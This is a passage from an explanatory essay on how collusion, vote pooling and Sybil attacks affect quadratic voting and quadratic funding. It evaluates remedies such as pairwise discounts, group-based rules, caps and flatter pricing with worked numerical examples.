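A person who opens several accounts can imitate a group of donors or voters. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. It exploits the same low price of first votes as pooling, but in a vote with credits it is more powerful, because each false account also brings a new budget. With 100 credits per account:

| | Credits spent | Votes for the bus line |
|---|---|---|
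| One bus supporter acting alone | 100 | 10 |
| One bus supporter pooling with three people who have other priorities | 400 | 20 |
| One bus supporter with four accounts | 400 | 40 |

The pool in the second row casts 20 votes on each of its members' four issues, using only credits that belong to real people who agreed to spend them that way. In the third row, 300 credits that should not exist all go to one person's cause.

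When votes depend on the number of coins held, a member can gain votes by splitting her coins among several accounts. With 100 coins in one account she gets 10 votes, but with 25 in each of four accounts she gets 20. Kovalchuk and colleagues seem to be mistaken in saying that the rule under which members cast their full weight on every proposal is safe from this attack, since the same split doubles her votes on every proposal.

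The remedies also differ. Secret ballots can make partners doubt one another's promises, but this doesn't work against one person who controls four accounts. Identity checks can remove that person's false accounts, but they don't stop four real people from making a deal.

RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* describes a public vote with thorough identity checks. In 2023, residents of a Harlem council district used quadratic voting to advise their council member on twelve spending proposals. The organisers checked everyone who registered against the electoral roll, then posted each eligible person a letter with a unique code. A fifth of those who registered were not on the roll and received no code. RadicalxChange lists outdated records, typing errors and attempts by ineligible people to take part as possible reasons.

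These checks made it hard for one resident to vote several times, but they would not have stopped parents at two schools from agreeing to support each other's projects. RadicalxChange does not mention looking for such agreements. Even a small agreement could have changed the ranking, because the fourth and fifth proposals received 94 and 93 votes. About 18 percent of voters left some of their credits unspent, perhaps because they did not understand the ballot. A school or tenants' association could have asked its members to spend those credits on its project without taking any from the other proposals they supported.

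## Can the rules be changed so that organised groups gain less?

Weyl came to think that the quadratic voting formula is flawed because it treats people as if they had no ties to each other. It takes the square root of the credits each person spends on an issue and adds up the roots. In *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, Weyl (2020) asks whether romantic partners, co-workers or members of the same religion should share one square root or have one each. His answer is nearly always "somewhere in between", and he expects tight social cliques to dominate the vote otherwise. He also thinks that much of what people call collusion is ordinary social life.

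A group gets far fewer votes if its members are counted as one person than if they are counted separately. If 100 people each spend *B* credits on the same issue, they cast 100√*B* votes when counted separately and √(100*B*), or 10√*B*, when counted as one person. With 100 credits each, that is 1,000 votes versus 100.

To see what lies in between, take two people who spend *a* and *b* credits. Separately they cast √*a* + √*b* votes, and the square of that is *a* + *b* + 2√(*ab*). If they counted as one person, the square would be *a* + *b*. The term 2√(*ab*) is therefore a bonus for being two people, and a rule can let each pair keep any share of it. For 100 people with 100 credits each:

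| Share of the bonus each pair keeps | Votes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 711 |
| 10% | 330 |
| None | 100 |

*⿻ Voting*, a chapter of *Plurality* by Weyl, Audrey Tang and others, gives a statistical reason to discount bloc votes. Independent votes tend to cancel one another out, so 10,000 of them sway a result only about as much as 100 votes that always go the same way. By this reasoning, a bloc with one vote per member has too much influence for its size.

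Discounting the votes of people who vote alike is a useful correction if they have made a deal or care about one another, but it makes the result worse if they vote alike because they want the same thing. If 10,000 commuters all want a bus line, their combined stake is 10,000 times that of one commuter, and quadratic voting finds the better outcome only if their votes add up in full.

### A discount for pairs who vote alike

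Buterin designed a discount for quadratic funding, in which the bonus is matching money. He set it out in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* (2019). His assumption is that two people who support the same things are probably coordinated to some degree, so the more their choices overlap, the less of their bonus they should keep. Miller and colleagues point out that taking the square root of a project's total funding turns any formula of this kind into a voting rule. For votes with credits, the pairwise discount works like this:

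1. For each pair of voters, multiply the credits they spent on an issue and take the square root. Add up the results for all issues and call the sum *T*.
2. Let the pair keep a share *M*/(*M* + *T*) of its bonus on every issue. The organisers choose *M*, and a smaller *M* means a harsher discount.
3. For each issue, add the credits spent on it to what remains of the pairs' bonuses, then take the square root.

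Suppose the two friends who want a bus line and longer library hours each put 50 credits into both, and *M* is 100. On each issue the square root of 50 × 50 is 50, so *T* is 100 and they keep half their bonus. The bus line gets √(50 + 50 + 50), or 12.2 votes, compared with 14.1 under plain quadratic voting and 10 without a deal.

In funding, the discount limits how much matching money each pair of people can gain by fraud. If two people each give $10,000 to a fake project that pays them back, the plain formula awards $20,000 in matching money. With *M* at $100, they get $198, and no pair can get more than $200.

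It does much less against pooling by large groups. In the earlier example, each of four proposals had 25 supporters and 40 opponents, and the supporters won all four by pooling. Here are the votes on each proposal with the discount:

| | No discount | *M* = 100 | *M* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 supporters, separately | 250 | 180 | 56 |
| All 100 supporters, pooling | 500 | 355 | 70 |
| 40 opponents, separately | 400 | 286 | 74 |

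With *M* at 100, pooling still nearly doubles the supporters' votes, and they still win. Two skate park supporters cast identical ballots, and so have a *T* of 100, whether they belong to the pool or have never met. The discount therefore shrinks strangers' votes about as much as the coalition's. With *M* at 1 the coalition loses, but only because the number of people on a side then hardly affects its vote total. Twenty-five people cast fewer votes than six people with nothing in common would cast under the plain rule.

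The main attraction of the pairwise discount is that it needs no information except the ballots. But someone has to compare individual ballots, so it does not suit a secret vote in which officials decrypt only the totals.

Groups can also arrange their votes to look less connected. Suppose three friends have different favourite issues, and each puts 50 credits into her own and 50 into the next friend's. Each pair overlaps on one issue instead of two, so *T* falls to 50 and they keep two-thirds of their bonus. Each issue gets 12.9 votes, compared with 12.2 for the two friends who split their credits evenly.

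### Groups that share a square root

Another approach is to take account of which groups people belong to. In *Decentralized Society*, Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin (2022) suggested discounting funding by how closely donors are connected, with non-transferable digital tokens recording their memberships. Weyl then worked on such rules with Joel Miller and Leon Erichsen in *Beyond Collusion Resistance*. In a summary of that paper, *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) argue that a formula cannot distinguish innocent coordination from planned collusion, so it should favour projects supported by different kinds of people.

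One of their designs, which Gitcoin adopted, gives a bonus to pairs of groups instead of pairs of individuals. In the current version:

1. The organisers list the groups and divide each voter's credits among the groups she belongs to.
2. For every two groups, they add up the credits from people who are in one but not the other, separately for each group.
3. They multiply the two sums, take the square root and double it. This is the bonus for that pair of groups.
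4. They add all the bonuses to the credits spent and take the square root.

Suppose voters A, B and C each put 4 credits into the bus line. If they have no ties, they cast 6 votes in total, as under the plain rule. If A and B are coworkers, their workplace has 8 credits and C has 4, so the bonus is 2√32, or 11.3. Adding the 12 credits spent gives 23.3, and the three cast the square root of that, or 4.83 votes. If B also sings in a choir with C, B belongs to both groups and is left out of the comparison. The bonus falls to 2√16, or 8, and the three cast √20, or 4.47 votes.

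An earlier version took an extra square root of a person's credits if she had any link to the other group. Lexicon's *Plural Voting Model*, the guide to a voting tool that uses this version, gives 4.24 votes for the case with the choir. This version is flawed because the discount depends on the size of the budget. If every voter had 100 times as many credits and spent them in the same proportions, A, B and C would lose 41 percent of their votes instead of 29 percent.

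According to Miller and colleagues, the extra square root also flattened results on Gitcoin. Groups overlapped so much that it applied to every contribution, and good projects got little more than weak ones. The designers switched to the milder rule, which doesn't guarantee that a group's extra contributions always bring diminishing returns. In *How Much Does Plural QF Reduce Collusion Compared to Normal QF?*, a discussion on Gitcoin's forum, one contributor recommends experimenting with the strength of the discount.

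If everyone belongs to exactly one group, both versions simply add up each group's credits and take one square root per group. For the four proposals, the result then depends on what the organisers' register shows:

| Groups on the register | Supporters, separately | Supporters, pooling | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 500 | 400 |
| One group of all 100 supporters | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| A group for each set of supporters and each set of opponents | 50 | 100 | 63 |

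If the register lists the whole coalition as one group, pooling gains it nothing, but its members lose four-fifths of the votes they would have had without any deal, while their opponents lose none. If the register lists the sets of supporters and opponents separately, pooling doubles the supporters' votes as before, and they win by 100 to 63. Pooling still works in this case because the rule treats each group as a voter, and groups can pool credits as individuals can.

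So the organisers need to know about alliances as well as memberships, and even memberships are hard to find out. Gitcoin looked at public blockchain records of which events donors had attended and which organisations they had joined, but only about 20 percent of donors had any such records. It then grouped donors who had given to exactly the same set of projects. Colluders could defeat this by each adding small gifts to a different set of other projects. Ten other projects allow 1,024 different sets, enough for 1,024 colluders to look unrelated.

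Gitcoin now treats each project's donors as a group, so someone who gives to several projects belongs to each group in proportion to what she gives. A volunteer who helps run its funding rounds complained that people who independently judge the same projects to be good "start getting penalized".

There is little evidence on how group-based rules perform in votes. Busch and McDowell say in *Plurality in Practice* that such rules have had little experimental validation. Miller and colleagues simulated 25 donors in five groups and found that their rule came closer to the best level of funding than the plain formula did, even when the groups were a poor guide to who cared about whom. But the simulation had only one project, so donors could not trade support across causes. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting* describes a voting tool that still uses the plain quadratic voting rule, and mentions membership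 tokens only as a possible aid to identifying agreement between groups.

### What a discount would do to unions and minorities

Suppose 1,000 members of a transport union each put 100 credits into the bus line. Under plain quadratic voting they cast 10,000 votes. If the union counts as one group, they cast √100,000, or about 316, votes. Thirty-two opponents with no recorded ties to one another, each also spending 100 credits, would cast 320 votes and win.

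The union's members may have made no deal and may all have wanted the bus line before they joined. Like-minded people gain nothing by pooling credits anyway. A religious or ethnic minority whose members support a measure because it protects them would face the same discount. The discount would be larger the more a person's neighbours, workmates and fellow worshippers are the same people.

The discount would also give people a strong reason to hide their ties. A worker who stays on the union's register adds about 0.16 votes to the total of 316, while one whose membership the organisers don't know about adds 10. Unions would find the discount hard to avoid because they keep formal membership lists, whereas a circle of business owners who meet for dinner keeps none. If the organisers relied on official records, the discount could reduce the votes of the kind of organisation workers depend on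 without affecting informal networks.

Miller and colleagues suggest that a city could use neighbourhoods or tax brackets as its groups. Using tax brackets would reward agreement between rich and poor, but it could give people very unequal influence when the brackets disagree. Suppose 1,000 people in a low bracket and 10 in the top one put all their credits into opposite sides of an issue. The low bracket casts 316 votes and the top one 31.6. The poorer side still wins, but each rich person counts for ten times as much as each poor one.

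Buterin accepts part of this criticism. A participant in the discussion of his proposal gave the example of people who back every measure on climate change and lose influence because they agree. Buterin replied that the rule does discriminate against genuinely strong preferences more than the plain formula does, but that this can be a good thing. He argued that close-knit groups need a subsidy less because they can already cooperate through social pressure or local taxes, for example, and that the money does more good if it encourages cooperation between groups. He added that climate projects should do well because they attract people from very different backgrounds.

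This defence is reasonable for matching money, because a group that gets a smaller match still keeps its own donations and can spend them on what it wants. It is weak for votes, because a minority that loses a vote on keeping its school open cannot make up for the loss with social pressure among its own members. A group with allies elsewhere would fare better under the discount, but small and unpopular minorities are the least likely to have such allies.

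### Letting the system pool for everyone

The opposite remedy is to give everyone the benefits of pooling without requiring them to join an organisation. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) offers some support for not trying to prevent collusion, since it describes collusion in voting as apparently unavoidable and, in politics, as equivalent to forming a party.

The earlier comparison of ballots to arrows comes from an online discussion that began with a proposal to automate collusion. After voting closes, a computer picks two voters and pools their credits for them. It does the same with other pairs until the ballots settle, then repeats the process a million times with different pairings. The final winners are the options that win most often across these runs.

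This looks ideal for the bus supporter and the library supporter, because each issue gets the same 14.14 votes as when both keep a deal, and neither has to trust the other.

However, a reply to the proposal showed how to exploit it, and its author had noticed the same kind of problem. The library supporter can vote against the bus line, which she doesn't mind at all, to cancel most of her friend's ballot. What remains when the computer adds the two ballots together is mostly support for the library, and the computer then spends both budgets in that proportion. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the votes for the bus line and the library, with a minus sign for votes against:

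| Bus supporter's ballot | Library supporter's ballot | Total after automatic pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 14.14, 14.14 |
| 10, 0 | −9, 4.36 | 4.47, 19.49 |
| 4.36, −9 | −9, 4.36 | −14.14, −14.14 |

In the second row, the library supporter gains 5.35 votes for her issue and her friend loses 9.67 for his. In the third row, both try the trick, and the computer casts 14.14 votes against each of their issues.

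Limiting the trades to issues on which the two voters already agree stops the trick, but people could still gain by exaggerating. Suppose one voter's honest ballot is 8 votes on the first issue and 6 on the second, and her partner's is 6 and 8. If both are honest, the computer gives each issue 14.14 votes. If she instead reports 9.36 and 3.52, the totals become 16 and 12, the same as if her partner had copied her honest ballot.

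The rules could also pool the whole electorate in one step. Every total would then grow by the same factor, so the winners would be the same as if nobody had pooled. But groups could still pool before they voted. The supporters of the four proposals would again lead by 500 votes to 400 on each, and the computer would enlarge their lead along with the totals.

### Smaller budgets, caps and flatter prices

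Simpler changes need no data about voters' ties. One is to put fewer issues under each budget, because *k* single-issue groups can multiply their votes by at most √*k*. This works if the ballot itself becomes shorter. Cutting it from twelve issues to three lowers the largest gain for such groups from a factor of 3.46 to 1.73. However, voters can then show how much they care about only three issues, and somebody has to settle the other nine another way.

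It can backfire if the organisers keep all twelve issues and divide the budget instead. Suppose each voter has 144 credits in total and there are twelve equal groups that each care about one issue:

| Separate budgets | Credits in each | Votes a person can cast on her own issue | Gain if all twelve groups pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 12 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 6.93 |
| 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 12 |

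With four budgets, a bus supporter has 108 credits she cannot spend on the bus line. She gives up nothing by promising them to other groups, so deals become more rewarding and easier to keep. If groups could make deals only within a single budget, the gain with four budgets would be 1.73, but unions and parties last from one ballot to the next, so they can make deals across budgets.

Smaller budgets also keep voters from showing how strongly they care. With twelve budgets, everyone who votes on an issue can cast the same 3.46 votes, which amounts to one person, one vote. Georgescu and colleagues describe a similar extreme, in which each voter has only one credit. The credit version then becomes one person, one vote, except that each voter has to choose which issue to vote on.

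A cap on votes per issue has much the same effect. If nobody may cast more than 5 votes on one proposal, each set of 25 supporters in the earlier example casts 125 votes when acting separately. When the four sets pool, each proposal still gets 500 votes, because each person can cast 5 votes on all four proposals with exactly 100 credits. The cap therefore raises the gain from pooling from twofold to fourfold. It also hides the difference between a person who would have cast 10 votes and one who would have cast 5. Score voting, in which people rate each option on a fixed scale, also has a cap, but as Georgescu and colleagues note, its votes use no credits, so nothing discourages people from giving extreme scores.

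A flatter price does reduce the gain from pooling, as the formula for different prices showed. Suppose *v* votes cost *v* to the power 1.5 instead of *v* squared. A person with 100 credits can then cast 21.5 votes on one issue. In the table, the supporters of the four proposals pool and the opponents do not:

| Rule | Supporters, separately | Supporters, pooling | Opponents | Result if supporters pool |
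|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting | 250 | 500 | 400 | All four pass |
| Cap of 5 votes per proposal | 125 | 500 | 200 | All four pass |
| Separate budget of 25 credits per proposal | 125 | 500 | 200 | All four pass |
| Price to the power 1.5 | 539 | 855 | 862 | All four fail |

The coalition narrowly loses under the flatter price, but slightly larger groups would win. With four groups, each would need at least 63 percent as many people as its opponents to win, compared with just over half under quadratic voting.

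A flatter price exaggerates differences in how strongly people feel. Lalley and Weyl proved that only a quadratic price makes votes proportional to what people have at stake. With a power of 1.5, someone who cares twice as much about the bus line as about the library would do best to cast about 20 votes on the bus line and 5 on the library, or four times as many. If people pay in money, a flatter price also makes joint action far more powerful, so this remedy suits only systems that use credits.

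Pricing votes at their number raised to the power 1.5, instead of squared, shifts power from people with mild concerns to those with a single strong one, even when voters spend credits rather than money. Under quadratic voting, five people who spend 4 credits each can match an opponent who spends 100. With a power of 1.5, it takes nine. The flatter price would therefore weaken coalitions of narrow interests, but also make it harder for a broad public to defeat any one of them.
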